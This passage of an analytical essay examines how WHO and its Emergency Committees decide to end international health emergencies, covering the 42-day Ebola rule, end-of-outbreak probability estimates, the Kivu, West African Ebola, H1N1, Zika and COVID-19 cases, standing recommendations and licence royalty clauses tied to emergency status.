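A committee that wanted to end an emergency sooner than the Director-General did would find it harder to make its view known, because it cannot put the question on its own agenda and its members cannot discuss the meetings in public.

### How consistently committees apply the definition

*An analysis of International Health Regulations Emergency Committees* (Mullen, Potter and colleagues, 2020) examined the official statements from all 66 committee meetings held between 2009 and early 2020, which covered nine events, and recorded which of the three conditions the committee had relied on in each. It found that committees often did not explain which conditions an event met, and interpreted the conditions differently from one event to the next. The table gives some of the paper's examples.

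| Condition | Treated one way | Treated another way |
|---|---|---|
| Extraordinary event | Gaps in knowledge about the virus counted for H1N1 and Zika | The committees never called MERS or COVID-19 extraordinary, although both viruses were new |
| International spread | The Hajj pilgrimage was a reason to keep the polio emergency open | The MERS committee did not cite the Hajj as a risk |
| Coordinated response | A need for coordination was enough for H1N1, polio and West African Ebola | For Ebola in Équateur, the existing response was good enough to make an emergency unnecessary |

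The Zika committee's first statement, which led to an emergency declaration, did not mention any of the three conditions for declaring one. The yellow fever committee acknowledged a risk of international spread and a need for more international support, but advised against declaring an emergency.

These findings cover only what committees published. Mullen and colleagues accept that members may have considered all three conditions carefully without saying so in a short statement. Their study also excluded press conferences, where chairs sometimes explained more.

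A later study, *How have PHEIC determinations changed since the COVID-19 pandemic?* (2025), covers 101 statements up to November 2023. It found that committees were still inconsistent but had begun to explain themselves better. The average statement grew from 1,020 words before COVID-19 to 2,992 afterwards, and the 2022 mpox committee was the first to discuss all three conditions in depth. One researcher did all the initial coding, so some of the finer judgements may be debatable, though this doesn't affect the word counts.

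The study also found that committees do not always take as much care in ending an emergency as in declaring one. The COVID-19 committee did not refer to all three conditions until the meeting at which it advised ending the emergency. At an earlier meeting, it had supported keeping the emergency open partly to maintain global attention, which is not one of the conditions. The mpox committee, by contrast, discussed the conditions at length when considering a declaration in 2022 but not when it advised ending the emergency in 2023.

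### Discretion or binding criteria

Critics want stricter criteria because the current ones leave room for politics. Durrheim, Gostin and Moodley wrote in The Lancet that the process often appears "more political than technical", in a passage reprinted by Medical Brief. *From PHEIC to PHECs*, a 2026 article on the separate emergency status that Africa's public health agency now has, notes frequent criticism of the committee's composition, deliberations and application of the criteria. If governments knew in advance what would end an emergency, they could plan for its end, and they would have grounds to complain if the Director-General kept it open for other reasons.

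The best argument for discretion is that outbreaks differ too much for one set of thresholds. When Tedros reported on the Bundibugyo epidemic in May 2026, Congo had only 51 confirmed cases. The tests in routine use in the region were designed for a different Ebola virus, and samples had to travel 1,700 kilometres to Kinshasa. A threshold based on confirmed cases could easily have delayed an emergency declaration. A threshold for ending an emergency would also be unreliable, because a country could get below it by testing less.

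A different reform would be to make the committee's advice binding. That would transfer the Director-General's discretion to unpaid experts whom he has chosen and who deliberate in private. In July 2022, it would have either prevented the declaration of an mpox emergency or led to an argument about what to do when the committee could not agree.

The COVID-19 committee criticised the all-or-nothing choice as too restrictive, and Tedros has favoured an intermediate level of alert. Wenham, Kavanagh and colleagues argue against graded alerts in *Problematic Traffic Light Approaches to Public Health Emergencies of International Concern (PHEICs)*.

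Mullen and colleagues' proposal is more modest, and I find it more convincing. Committees would go through the three conditions at every meeting, list the evidence for and against each one and explain how they had interpreted it. WHO would write guidelines on what the conditions mean, train committee members to apply them and add experts in global health law, who had not sat on any of the committees that Mullen and colleagues studied. The Director-General would keep his discretion, but a committee that advised against an emergency because it saw "no added benefit" would have to say which condition the event had failed to meet.

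## Judging whether an emergency is over: four early cases

The Regulations set no numerical test for ending an emergency, so the decisions of Directors-General are the best guide to what "over" means in practice. The four earliest endings rested on three grounds. Ebola in eastern Congo had stopped spreading by June 2020. H1N1 influenza in August 2010 and Ebola in West Africa in March 2016 were still infecting people, but they had become ordinary enough for countries to manage. Zika was still a serious problem in November 2016, but its emergency ended because the committee thought a long-term programme would suit it better.

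### Kivu: the virus stopped spreading

The Kivu epidemic was the second largest Ebola outbreak on record. Congo reported 3,470 cases and 2,287 deaths between August 2018 and June 2020 (WHO, 2020). No new confirmed cases appeared after 27 April 2020, and the last patient tested negative for the second time on 13 May. Congo's health minister declared the outbreak over on 25 June. The committee met the next day and agreed that the event was no longer an international emergency, and Tedros ended the emergency immediately (statement reprinted in Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy, *Ebola*, 2020).

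A run of days without cases is weak evidence that an outbreak has ended unless people are looking for cases. In the week before the announcement, health workers in Kivu received an average of 2,790 alerts a day and investigated almost all of them within 24 hours. About 428 a day were suspected cases that needed a laboratory test, and eight laboratories tested 3,219 samples in a week. Ebola was therefore unlikely to be spreading widely unnoticed, although armed groups still made parts of the region hard to reach.

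Another Ebola outbreak had begun before this one ended. On 1 June 2020 Congo announced cases in Équateur, a province in the west of the country. The two outbreaks were far apart, and genetic sequencing found that they were unrelated, according to WHO's regional office for Africa. The committee's remit covered only the three eastern provinces, so Tedros could end one Ebola emergency while Ebola was spreading elsewhere in Congo. He did not declare an international emergency over the Équateur outbreak, which reached 119 confirmed and 11 probable cases, with 55 deaths.

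Some risk remained in Kivu because the virus lives in wild animals in the region and can persist for months in survivors' body fluids. WHO rated this risk as moderate for Congo and its neighbours and low for the world. It also warned that COVID-19, cholera, measles and the Équateur outbreak could make it harder for Congo to spot a return of the disease.

### The 42-day rule

Congo could declare the outbreak over because it had completed the 42-day waiting period that WHO recommends for Ebola. The count starts when the last known patient has tested negative twice or, if the patient died, after a safe burial. The wait is twice the maximum incubation period, the time between infection and first symptoms, which is 21 days. Anyone the last patient infected should have fallen ill in the first 21 days. The second 21 days are a margin in case health workers missed somebody.

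The rule for declaring an outbreak over varies by disease. *A Quantitative Framework for Defining the End of an Infectious Disease Outbreak* (Djaafara, Imai and colleagues, 2020) lists several versions. Angola and Congo waited for six months without a case of yellow fever, and South Sudan waited for seven weeks without a case of cholera. For meningitis in Nigeria, the weekly count only had to stay below an epidemic threshold for eight weeks, so the outbreak could be declared over while people were still catching the disease.

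After the 42 days, a country recovering from Ebola keeps up heightened surveillance for another 90. WHO has not been consistent about which period matters for ending an international emergency. Tedros ended the Kivu emergency one day into the 90-day period. In West Africa, Margaret Chan ended the emergency only after Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone had all completed both periods for their original chains of infection. Guinea had done so two days earlier.

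The rule can fail in several ways. It is meant for ordinary spread from one sick person to the next, but Ebola can also spread more slowly. A man can pass on the virus through sex more than a year after he recovers, so a new case can appear long after the count has finished. The virus can also enter the population again from an animal. The 21-day maximum comes from limited samples of patients, so a few people may take longer to fall ill. Health workers may also have missed cases that came after the last known patient.

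WHO declared Liberia free of Ebola in May 2015, but cases reappeared. In September it more cautiously declared an end to Ebola transmission in Liberia, and two months later there were cases again. When WHO announced the end of the "latest" outbreak in January 2016, it added that it expected more flare-ups. *How epidemics end* (Charters and Heitman, 2021), which recounts these declarations, quotes a news report that nobody was wearing the "Ebola free" T-shirts that had followed the earlier announcements.

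In Kivu, the rule nearly led Congo to declare the outbreak over too early. Congo had expected to make the declaration in April 2020, but a new case appeared three days before the planned date and the count started again, according to Euronews (2020). A missed chain of infection or a relapse in a survivor is a more likely cause of such a late case than ordinary spread from the last known patient, and WHO had seen relapses in this outbreak.

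### The probability that an outbreak is over

After waiting the required 42 days, officials still do not know whether the chance of another case is one in ten or one in a thousand. Epidemiologists have tried to calculate this chance directly.

In *Objective Determination of End of MERS Outbreak, South Korea, 2015* (2016), Nishiura, Miyamatsu and Mizumoto estimated the chance of another case as the outbreak ended. Doctors had diagnosed the last case on 4 July 2015. The longest incubation period for MERS is 14 days, so under WHO's rule the earliest date for an announcement was 2 August. Nishiura and colleagues used the Korean case data to estimate how many people each patient infected and how long those people took to fall ill. By their estimate, the chance of another case fell below 5% on 21 July and to 1% on 23 July. Any threshold between 0.5% and 10% gave a date from 21 to 24 July. The calculation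 supported the Korean government's original plan to announce the end on 27 July, when the last person in quarantine was due for release.

Nishiura and colleagues objected that WHO's rule has no theoretical justification for using the incubation period or for doubling it. They also acknowledged that the main weakness of their own method is that it ignores undiagnosed cases. They thought this was acceptable in South Korea, where officials had traced every possible contact late in the outbreak, but not for Ebola in West Africa.

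To see how much unreported cases matter, suppose that the last known Ebola patient fell ill on day 0 and that everyone who fell ill earlier is no longer infectious. Suppose also that each patient infects 0.6 people on average, one of the values that Djaafara and colleagues used for a declining outbreak. In the West African epidemic, the gap between a patient's first symptoms and those of the people they infected averaged 15.3 days, with a standard deviation of 9.3 days. If the gaps here have the same average and spread and follow a gamma distribution, which has a long tail, about 23% of the people a patient infects fall ill more than 21 days after the patient did, and about 1.5% more than 42 days after.

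If clinics report every case, the calculation is short. After 21 days without a new case, the expected number still to come is 0.6 × 0.227, or 0.136. If the number of people each patient infects follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for random counts, the chance that there are none is:

e^(−0.136) ≈ 87%

After 42 days the expected number is 0.6 × 0.0146, or about 0.009, and the chance that the outbreak is over is 99%.

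If clinics report only half of all cases, the last known patient may have infected someone who never reached a clinic, and that person may have infected others. After 42 days without a reported case, the average number of unreported people whom the patient infected and whose undetected chains of infection will produce another case is about 0.03. Adding the earlier 0.009 gives roughly 0.04, so the chance that the outbreak is over falls to 96%.

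The table gives the chance that no further case will occur, reported or not.

| Days since the last known patient fell ill | All cases reported | Half reported | A quarter reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 87% | 81% | 77% |
| 42 | 99% | 96% | 93% |
| 49 | 99.7% | 98% | 95% |
| 63 | over 99.9% | 99% | 98% |

After 42 days without a reported case, the chance of another case is about 1% if clinics report every case and about 7% if they report a quarter of them. The result also depends on how contagious the disease still is. If each patient infected an average of 0.9 people instead of 0.6, and clinics reported half of all cases, the chance that the outbreak was over at 42 days would be about 92%.

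These figures are probably too optimistic. They leave out unreported people who fell ill before the last known patient and may still be infecting others, as well as infection from survivors and animals.

The days in the table run from the patient's first symptoms, but WHO starts its count at recovery or burial. In West Africa, the average time from first symptoms was 8.2 days to death and 15.1 days to recovery. WHO's 42 days would therefore end around day 50 if the last patient died and around day 57 if the patient recovered, so the rule gives less assurance after a death.

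Djaafara and colleagues raised this problem and simulated outbreaks with unreported cases, patients who were not isolated, and a few people who infect many others. (In 2019, Thompson and colleagues had already simulated how underreporting affects the end of Ebola outbreaks.) They concluded that WHO's 42-day period is too short and too sensitive to underreporting. They proposed a preliminary declaration 63 days after the last known patient's first symptoms, then 90 days of heightened surveillance before the official end. In most of their scenarios, this sequence gave more than 95% confidence that the outbreak was over.

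WHO's rule was too slow for MERS in South Korea and, on this analysis, too quick for Ebola. The two results are compatible because South Korea traced contacts thoroughly and could rely on its case count, which is much harder in a poor region during a war. *Optimizing the timing of an end-of-outbreak declaration*, a study of Ebola in Congo, argues more generally that the chance of further cases depends on the outbreak as well as the time since the last case.

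The advantage of a fixed rule is that anyone can apply it. *Exact calculation of end-of-outbreak probabilities using contact tracing data* acknowledges this but argues for a more quantitative approach. Calculating the probability that an outbreak is over requires an estimate of the reporting rate, which is what officials are least likely to know. A government in a hurry could choose an estimate that makes the outbreak look more likely to be over. The best approach is probably to keep a fixed minimum wait and use the calculation to decide whether to extend it.

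### West African Ebola: flare-ups that countries could handle

The West African epidemic caused around 30,000 cases and 11,310 deaths, according to Keïta, Conté and colleagues in *Lessons learned by surveillance during the tail-end of the Ebola outbreak* (2017). When Chan ended the emergency on 29 March 2016, she told journalists that an Ebola cluster Guinea had reported on 17 March was still active, and that health workers had identified nearly 1,000 contacts, 142 of them at high risk (WHO (2016)).

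The committee knew this and advised her to end the emergency anyway. In its statement, reprinted in University of Toledo's *WHO announces the end of the Ebola public health emergency* (2016), the committee addressed each part of the definition. It concluded that Ebola in West Africa was no longer extraordinary, that the risk of international spread was low, and that the affected countries could respond quickly to new cases.

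The evidence for the last point was good. The original chains of infection had ended in all three countries. Survivors had since set off twelve new clusters, with decreasing frequency, and health workers had stopped eleven of them. None of the eleven had gone beyond two generations of cases, meaning that the virus had spread no further than the people infected by the first cases. Response teams now had a vaccine, unlike in any earlier Ebola outbreak, and laboratories could sequence the virus from individual patients to trace where each chain had started.

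"Ordinary" here meant manageable, not rare or harmless. The committee expected more clusters and judged that the countries would contain them. This is a sensible test, because a flare-up is much less dangerous when people know how to stop it. But it also makes the decision to end an emergency depend on a forecast about the response. If money or staff disappeared, the event could become extraordinary again without any change in the virus.

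Chan said the committee had counted both national and international capacity when it concluded that new clusters were containable, and WHO still had hundreds of experienced staff in the three countries. The decision was defensible, although it is a little odd to end an international emergency on the ground that the international response is working well. One failed condition is enough to end an emergency, and the committee also judged the risk of spread by air travel to be extremely low.

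The timing also raised the suspicion that WHO wanted to move its attention to Zika, which Chan had declared an emergency eight weeks earlier. Robert Steffen, the committee's vice-chair, denied that Zika had in any way dictated the decision (Medical Xpress, 2016). The completed surveillance periods support him, because Guinea finished its 90 days on 27 March and the committee met two days later.

Chan said she might reconvene the committee if necessary. WHO next declared an Ebola emergency in July 2019, for an outbreak in Congo.

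### H1N1: a pandemic virus became seasonal flu

Nobody expected the H1N1 virus to disappear, so the committee looked at whether it was behaving like ordinary flu. By August 2010 most countries were no longer seeing outbreaks out of season, and the virus was spreading less intensely than in 2009 and early 2010, according to the US health department's *WHO Declares End to 2009 H1N1 Influenza Pandemic* (2010). PAHO reported that the virus had also stopped crowding out other flu viruses.

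The committee's advice was unanimous, even though some countries still had significant H1N1 epidemics (KFF). Its members said they had needed to wait for data from the southern hemisphere's winter before they could judge the global situation with reasonable confidence. Flu normally peaks in winter, so a quiet northern spring would have been weak evidence that the emergency was over.

Because WHO waited, it declared the pandemic over after many governments had scaled back their responses. Jordans (2010) reported for the Associated Press, in *WHO says swine flu pandemic is over*, that many had begun cancelling vaccine orders and closing telephone hotlines months earlier. Hong Kong had lowered its response from "emergency" to "alert" on 24 May, according to the Hong Kong Government's *Government welcomes WHO's announcement of post-pandemic period* (2010). Meanwhile, the dispute over the advisers'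 links to vaccine makers was continuing, and the emergency was easy to criticise once governments had stopped acting on it.

WHO had a reasonable excuse for waiting, because the Director-General has to judge every country's flu season, while a national government judges only its own. Ending the emergency in May would have meant guessing how the season would go in Australia, New Zealand and southern Africa. But the delay probably did little for anyone's safety, since most governments had already stood down their emergency responses.

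When the emergency ended, WHO warned that local outbreaks were still possible and that H1N1 could cause serious illness in younger people and pregnant women, according to Fierce Healthcare's *H1N1 flu pandemic is over, World Health Organization announces*. H1N1 has since circulated as a seasonal flu virus, and no influenza virus has led to another international emergency.

### Zika: the problem became long-term

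The Zika emergency was about an unexplained cluster of birth defects more than the virus. In February 2016 Brazil was reporting an unusually high number of babies with microcephaly, an abnormally small head, along with other neurological disorders. French Polynesia had seen a similar cluster. Both clusters coincided in time and place with Zika infections, but nobody had shown that the virus caused them, and the committee wanted urgent, coordinated research to find out.

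By November researchers had demonstrated the link. According to WHO's *Fifth meeting of the Emergency Committee under the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2016), the committee concluded that Zika was "a significant enduring public health challenge requiring intense action" but no longer an international emergency. It asked for a sustained programme of work with dedicated resources and approved WHO's plan for the transition. Chan ended the emergency the same day, 18 November, and reissued the temporary recommendations so that the new programme could include them.

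The emergency therefore ended because its main question had been answered, even though the answer was bad news. Evidence about the epidemic itself was mixed. In the week before the meeting, no new country or territory had reported mosquito-borne Zika, but Argentina and Guadeloupe had reported microcephaly or similar malformations possibly linked to the virus for the first time (WHO's *Zika situation report* (2016)).

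Two months earlier, the committee had kept the emergency open because Zika was still reaching new places and there were "considerable gaps in understanding" (WHO's *Fourth meeting of the Emergency Committee* (2016)). In November many gaps remained, but the committee now treated them as a reason for sustained research, which it called the best way to fill them, rather than for an emergency. Both views are reasonable, but the November statement identifies only one gap that had closed, the link between Zika and microcephaly.

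Like the "no added benefit" advice on Ebola in 2019, this ground for ending is hard to reconcile with the definition, which covers only the event itself. The best defence is that the event became less extraordinary once its cause was known. That argument works for Zika, but it could also justify ending an emergency over any disease that scientists have come to understand, however many people it is harming. The success of such an ending also depends on the programme that follows it. WHO has not declared a second Zika emergency.

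### Did the endings release donors too soon?

Critics have accused WHO of declaring Ebola emergencies too slowly and ending them too early. According to Charters and Heitman, the second complaint is that an ending releases aid agencies and donors "to focus their energies elsewhere". When the West African emergency ended in 2016, Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone still needed money to test survivors, run laboratories and watch for new clusters, but the ending gave donors a natural moment to leave. The same objection applies to Zika, where families would need help for years.

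WHO replies with the legal point that ending an emergency does not mean that the disease, or the social and economic damage, is over. It has also asked donors to stay. In March 2016 the committee stressed the "crucial need for continued international donor and technical support", and Chan said the three countries still needed the full support of the international community. The Zika committee asked for dedicated resources, and in 2020 the Kivu committee asked donors to keep funding a 90-day national response plan.

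The legal reply is correct, but it does not address the complaint, which is about how donors behave. A finance ministry official who sees the headline "emergency over" may not read as far as the request for money, and the committee's requests are not binding. WHO's officials evidently expected this problem, since they kept making the request.

But the critics may overestimate how much money an open emergency raises. Funding has been short even during emergencies, including the Bundibugyo epidemic of 2026. The complaint would be stronger if Charters and Heitman gave figures for the money donors withdrew after each emergency ended. If donors were already losing interest by March 2016, keeping the emergency open for another six months might have raised little. It would also have prolonged the stigma on three countries still facing travel and trade restrictions, which the committee wanted governments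 to lift immediately.

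## What replaces the emergency once it is closed

The Regulations do not require a plan for managing the disease after an emergency ends. Article 12(5) is about the event and its risks, so the Director-General could lawfully end an emergency without one. In practice, committees have wanted to see a plan. For example, the Zika committee approved WHO's transition plan at the meeting where it advised ending the emergency.

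The COVID-19 committee prepared more thoroughly. Before its last meeting, on 4 May 2023, it asked WHO's staff for briefings on moving COVID-19 surveillance into the existing flu network, on how longer-term advice is issued and on what would happen to vaccines and tests that WHO had cleared for emergency use. At the meeting Tedros announced a response plan for 2023 to 2025, according to WHO (2023). He ended the emergency the next day and issued interim recommendations for the following three months, advising countries to move COVID-19 vaccination into routine programmes, keep reporting deaths and variants, prepare their regulators to approve products permanently and stop asking travellers for proof of vaccination. The committee warned that this was "not the time to stop work or dismantle systems".

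When an emergency ends, the Emergency Committee stops meeting regularly, but fairly little else stops immediately. WHO separately grades emergencies internally to guide how much staff and money it puts into a response, and a disease can keep its grade after the international emergency ends. Mpox was still a graded emergency in mid-2026, according to WHO's *Multi-country outbreak of mpox, external situation report 67* (2026).

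### Standing recommendations

The Regulations' main tool for a lasting risk is the standing recommendation, which is non-binding advice on health measures for "routine or periodic application". The Director-General or any State Party can propose a set of recommendations, but the Director-General must get advice from a Review Committee of outside experts before issuing them. The committee works from a draft. In 2023 the mpox committee considered whether the proposed recommendations were necessary and appropriate, and what they should cover (WHO (2023)).

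| | Temporary recommendations | Standing recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| When the Director-General can issue them | During an emergency, or afterwards to prevent or detect a recurrence | For any specific, ongoing health risk |
| Who advises him | Emergency Committee | Review Committee |
| How long they last | Three months, with extensions | As long as he decides |
| Whether they go to the World Health Assembly | Not required | Required, "for its consideration" |
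| Whether they bind countries | No | No |

Based on the wording of the Regulations, Nannini and Burci (2024) conclude in *Standing Recommendations under the International Health Regulations (2005)* that standing recommendations can be issued without an emergency before or after them. They suggest that the Assembly's role was probably meant to give governments some political oversight of long-term measures that could affect travel and trade. Nannini is a lawyer at WHO, writing in a personal capacity.

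Temporary and standing recommendations are not binding, but they serve as a legal benchmark for national measures, so a government that goes further than WHO advises may have to justify itself. Standing recommendations keep that benchmark in place after the emergency has ended.

### The COVID-19 and mpox recommendations

The Regulations had been in force for 16 years before a Director-General issued standing recommendations. Tedros issued them for COVID-19 on 9 August 2023 and for mpox on 21 August. For COVID-19, he asked countries to update their national plans, keep up surveillance and continue sending WHO data on deaths, illness, genetic sequences and how well vaccines were working. For mpox, he asked for national plans and laboratory-based surveillance.

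WHO issued both sets of standing recommendations slightly late. The COVID-19 Review Committee first met on 27 July and approved its report on 4 August, the day the temporary recommendations expired (WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024)). Tedros issued the new set five days later. For mpox, the gap was 11 days. The delays probably did no harm, because countries could carry on as before, but WHO had known the expiry dates for three months.

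Tedros extended the COVID-19 recommendations on 30 April 2025, the day they were due to expire, according to WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2025). It is unclear whether they were still in force in late 2026. If the extension was for a year, like those for mpox, they lapsed in April 2026 unless he renewed them.

The mpox recommendations originally ran to 20 August 2024. On 14 August, Tedros declared the second mpox emergency, and he then extended the recommendations for a year, citing the new emergency as one reason (WHO (2024)). In 2025 he extended them for another year, saying they were still needed to limit the international spread of mpox and its effects on health (WHO (2025)). A further extension keeps them in force until August 2027, according to allAfrica's *11 African Countries Record 1,153 Mpox Cases in Six Weeks* (2026).

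Standing recommendations therefore did not prevent a second mpox emergency, though it would be unfair to expect that of non-binding advice. They did make the end of the second emergency easier. The long-term advice was already in place when Tedros ended it in September 2025, so there was no gap like the one in 2023.

The Assembly's oversight has been weak. It received the mpox recommendations in May 2024, nine months after Tedros had issued them and less than three months before they were due to expire. Extensions go to the Assembly only "for information". WHO planned to present the 2025 mpox extension in May 2026, again about three months before it was due to expire. Governments can still object to a set of recommendations, but most of its term has usually passed by the time they meet.

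### Whether countries followed them

There is little direct evidence on whether countries follow temporary or standing recommendations. According to Nannini and Burci, the Regulations do not provide for any monitoring of this. WHO's annual report to the Assembly does not show which countries have taken up the temporary recommendations, and Nannini and Burci expected the same for standing ones.

Many countries probably did not fully follow one of the main recommendations, to keep up surveillance, though the evidence is indirect. In May 2023, Tedros was concerned that countries were sending WHO much less COVID-19 data. By mid-2026, WHO was reporting that mpox surveillance was declining, even though countries were still confirming more than a thousand cases a month. In September, it cautioned that the figures for Africa might be too low because of reduced surveillance and late reports.

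The recommendations may still have had an effect, because surveillance might have fallen further without them. Some countries may have wanted to follow the advice but lacked the money for laboratories. WHO could learn more by publishing whether and how often each country still reports, since it already receives the reports.

### Arrangements that depended on the emergency

WHO had cleared many COVID-19 vaccines and tests through emergency use listing, which is faster than its normal approval, and these listings remained in effect after the emergency ended. Tedros continued to authorise the procedure, which gave manufacturers time to apply for prequalification, WHO's ordinary quality assessment. WHO similarly extended the mpox vaccine authorisations to August 2026 when it ended that emergency in 2025, according to International SOS's *WHO ends Public Health Emergency of International Concern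 for mpox* (2025). Most COVID-19 treatments were older medicines that regulators had already licensed for other diseases, so the end of the emergency did not affect their approval.

Donor money seems to be less formally tied to emergency status. COVAX, the scheme that supplied COVID-19 vaccines to poorer countries, promised to keep delivering funded doses throughout 2023. During the 2024 mpox emergency, WHO and its partners set up a system for sharing out scarce vaccines. They launched its permanent successor, a global stockpile funded by the international vaccine fund Gavi, on 27 August 2026 (WHO's *Global initiative launched to improve access to mpox vaccines* (2026)), almost a year after the emergency ended. Gavi's board had approved the stockpile in 2025, so the delay was mostly in setting it up.

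National emergency powers normally depend on national law, and governments can start and end them on their own dates. In August 2026 WHO advised Congo to declare or maintain a health emergency over Ebola "in accordance with domestic laws". A few national laws refer to WHO. Brazil's Law 13,979 of February 2020 provided that the country's COVID-19 emergency could not last longer than WHO's, but Brazil ended its emergency in 2022, before WHO ended its emergency, so the limit never took effect.

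Pfizer's licence for its COVID-19 pill has the clearest link to the status. The company signed it on 15 November 2021 with the Medicines Patent Pool, a non-profit foundation that negotiates licences so that other manufacturers can make cheaper versions of patented drugs (Medicines Patent Pool's *License Agreement* (2021)). It allows sales in 95 countries with about 53% of the world's population. In the foundation's summary, the licence is "royalty free during the WHO Public Health Emergency of International Concern" (Medicines Patent Pool). After that, manufacturers owe Pfizer:

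- 5% of net sales to governments and other public purchasers
- 10% of net sales to commercial buyers
- nothing on sales in low-income countries, or on pills made and sold where Pfizer has neither a patent nor regulatory exclusivity

Suppose an Indian manufacturer sold $10 million worth of the pills to Kenya's government. It would have owed Pfizer nothing on 4 May 2023, but a week later it would have owed $500,000, or $1 million if the buyers were private pharmacies. The same sales in Rwanda would have been free of royalties on either date because the licence classes Rwanda as low-income. The licence puts 29 of the 95 countries in that group, so the end of the emergency could raise costs in most of the others.

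The waiver lasted almost 18 months, but generic manufacturers could use only part of it, because the foundation did not announce them until March 2022 (Medicines Patent Pool (2022)) and they then had to set up production and obtain approval. Merck's earlier licence for its own COVID-19 pill, which covered 105 countries, had the same kind of waiver, according to Medicines Law & Policy's *A second Covid-19 treatment will now be made available*.

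### Who gains from the closing date

These clauses give companies and buyers opposite interests in when an emergency ends. Pfizer would collect royalties sooner if Tedros ended the COVID-19 emergency early, while manufacturers and health ministries in middle-income countries would benefit from a later end. The Director-General must consult these countries' governments before he ends an emergency, and they can also propose ending it.

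I doubt that this affected the timing in 2023. The sums were probably modest, since demand for COVID-19 treatment was falling along with hospital admissions, and there were much stronger reasons to end the emergency. But WHO's report of the final meeting covers the effect on vaccines, tests and the regulatory status of medicines without mentioning royalties. A committee should at least know which contracts its advice will trigger. Its members already have to declare commercial interests, and shares in a company with a clause like Pfizer's are plainly relevant to a decision to end an emergency. The H1N1 dispute arose partly because declaring a pandemic activated vaccine contracts, and ending an emergency can have similar financial effects.

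AstraZeneca had promised not to profit from its COVID-19 vaccine during the pandemic, but some of its contracts reportedly let the company itself judge when the pandemic was over. If so, AstraZeneca could choose when it became free to raise its prices, which gave buyers much less protection than a decision by WHO would have.

Pfizer's clause is better in this respect, because neither side controls the trigger and anyone can check whether the emergency is still open. It is also clearer than a clause about the "pandemic", since the Regulations have a procedure for ending an emergency but none for declaring a pandemic over. But WHO chooses its date for public health reasons, and buyers may get no notice of a price rise. A clause that kept the waiver for six or twelve months after the emergency would fix most of this and make the exact closing date matter less to either side.

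### The debate over an intermediate alert

Some of these problems arise because an event is either an international emergency or it is not. During the negotiations on the 2024 amendments, several governments, including the United States, proposed adding intermediate alerts.

The case for an intermediate level is strongest at the start of an outbreak. In June 2022, most members of the mpox committee opposed a declaration but were clearly worried, and they could not recommend a lower alert because none existed. At the end of an emergency, a lower level would give donors and companies time to adjust before support stopped altogether.

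Wenham, Kavanagh and colleagues oppose graded alerts. I think the most serious objection is that many governments essentially ignored the full COVID-19 alarm in January 2020, so a lower-level alert would probably have achieved even less. It might also have taught governments that they could safely wait for the higher level. Each new level would need its own definition, and committees already apply the existing one inconsistently. The affected country might face travel bans at the lower level too, which would give it another reason to report outbreaks late. WHO might also leave a disease at the lower level indefinitely, because that would be easier than deciding that the risk had become routine.

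These objections are weaker when an emergency is ending. By then, governments have already responded or failed to, and the affected country would be moving to a milder status. An intermediate level that WHO could use only when ending an emergency would avoid most of the difficulties, although it would still need a time limit.

The 2024 amendments added a level above the ordinary emergency, the pandemic emergency, but none below it. This may help WHO convey how serious the worst events are, but it does not help with an outbreak that falls just short of an emergency or has just stopped being one.

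Nannini and Burci, writing a few months before the Assembly adopted the amendments, expected standing recommendations to matter more if the proposal for intermediate alerts failed. The Director-General can issue them without an emergency, so in principle could use them early to prevent one. But WHO was slow to issue them in 2023, taking 96 days after the end of the COVID-19 emergency and 102 days after the end of the mpox emergency. It could move faster, but it would still have to convene a Review Committee and wait for its advice, and an outbreak like the one in Ituri in 2026 can grow a great deal in a few weeks. Standing recommendations are therefore a poor substitute for an intermediate level before an emergency, though a reasonable one afterwards, when there is time to prepare them.

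## How the COVID-19 emergency was ended

WHO ended the COVID-19 emergency 16 months after its advisers first raised the subject. Didier Houssin, who chaired the Emergency Committee, said at a press conference on 5 May 2023 that its members had told WHO's staff in January 2022 to prepare for the day when COVID-19 would no longer qualify as an emergency (WHO, 2023). The staff were to work out which criteria to apply, what precautions to take and how to explain the change. The committee still advised keeping the emergency open at the January 2022 meeting and the next four, and Tedros agreed each time.

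### Why the committee kept it open in 2022

The January 2022 decision was easy. The Omicron wave was near its peak, and countries were reporting roughly 50,000 deaths a week. Excerpts in the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *IHR Emergency Committee* (2022) show that the committee was unanimous.

By 11 April 2022 countries were reporting fewer deaths than at any time in the previous two years, and WHO had just published a plan for ending the emergency that year. The committee still agreed unanimously that the emergency should continue. According to WHO's *Statement on the eleventh meeting of the International Health Regulations* (2022), the committee argued that the virus had not yet "established its ecological niche", meaning that it had not settled into a stable pattern of circulation. The virus was evolving unpredictably and spreading among several animal species, so low deaths in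 spring did not reliably indicate what would happen in autumn.

Events soon bore this out. When the committee met on 8 July, reported cases had risen by 30% in two weeks as new descendants of Omicron spread. Members accepted that case numbers no longer rose in step with severe illness and deaths, but in WHO's *Statement on the twelfth meeting of the International Health Regulations* (2022) they gave four reasons to continue:

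- cases were growing faster in many countries
- the virus kept changing, while cuts in testing and genetic sequencing made the changes harder to assess
- governments were not using protective measures in proportion to the spread
- scientists, politicians and the public disagreed about how serious the risk was

Only the first two reasons are about the disease. The others are complaints about the response, and they fit the definition only if a poor response shows that countries need more international coordination, which is roughly how the committee used them. But governments lose interest in any long emergency, so if their loss of interest is a reason to continue, the emergency may never end.

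In October the committee consisted of Houssin, 18 other members and 11 advisers, according to Medical Xpress (2022). Weekly deaths were close to their lowest since the pandemic began, but members advised continuing the emergency because COVID-19 was killing more people than other respiratory viruses, a northern winter was coming, nobody could predict the next variants, and many people at high risk could not get vaccines or treatment.

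WHO (2022) reported that the committee also expected "meaningful progress" on three priorities to make it possible to end the emergency at a future meeting. Countries would have to strengthen surveillance and vaccinate at-risk groups, widen access to affordable treatments, and plan better for future pandemics. This was the closest the committee came to publishing criteria. It set no deadline and did not define meaningful progress, but it asked WHO to study what harm ending the emergency might do.

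### The wave in China and the January 2023 meeting

Tedros was more optimistic than his advisers for much of this period. In September 2022 he said the end of the pandemic was in sight, and in mid-December, with about 10,000 deaths reported a week, he hoped to end the emergency in 2023. But China had abandoned its "zero-COVID" restrictions earlier that month, and infections there were soaring. One study estimated that 900 million people there had caught the virus by 11 January (Prater, 2023, *Believe it or not, it's still officially a pandemic, the WHO says*, Fortune).

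The committee met on 27 January 2023. Countries had reported more than 170,000 deaths in the previous eight weeks, an average of about 21,000 a week and twice the December figure. Jay Varma, a former US health official who had worked in China, told Prater that WHO should extend the emergency because of the outbreak in China and the risk of a new variant. In Africa, by contrast, new cases in the first three weeks of January were 97% lower than a year earlier, although some of the drop probably reflected underreporting.

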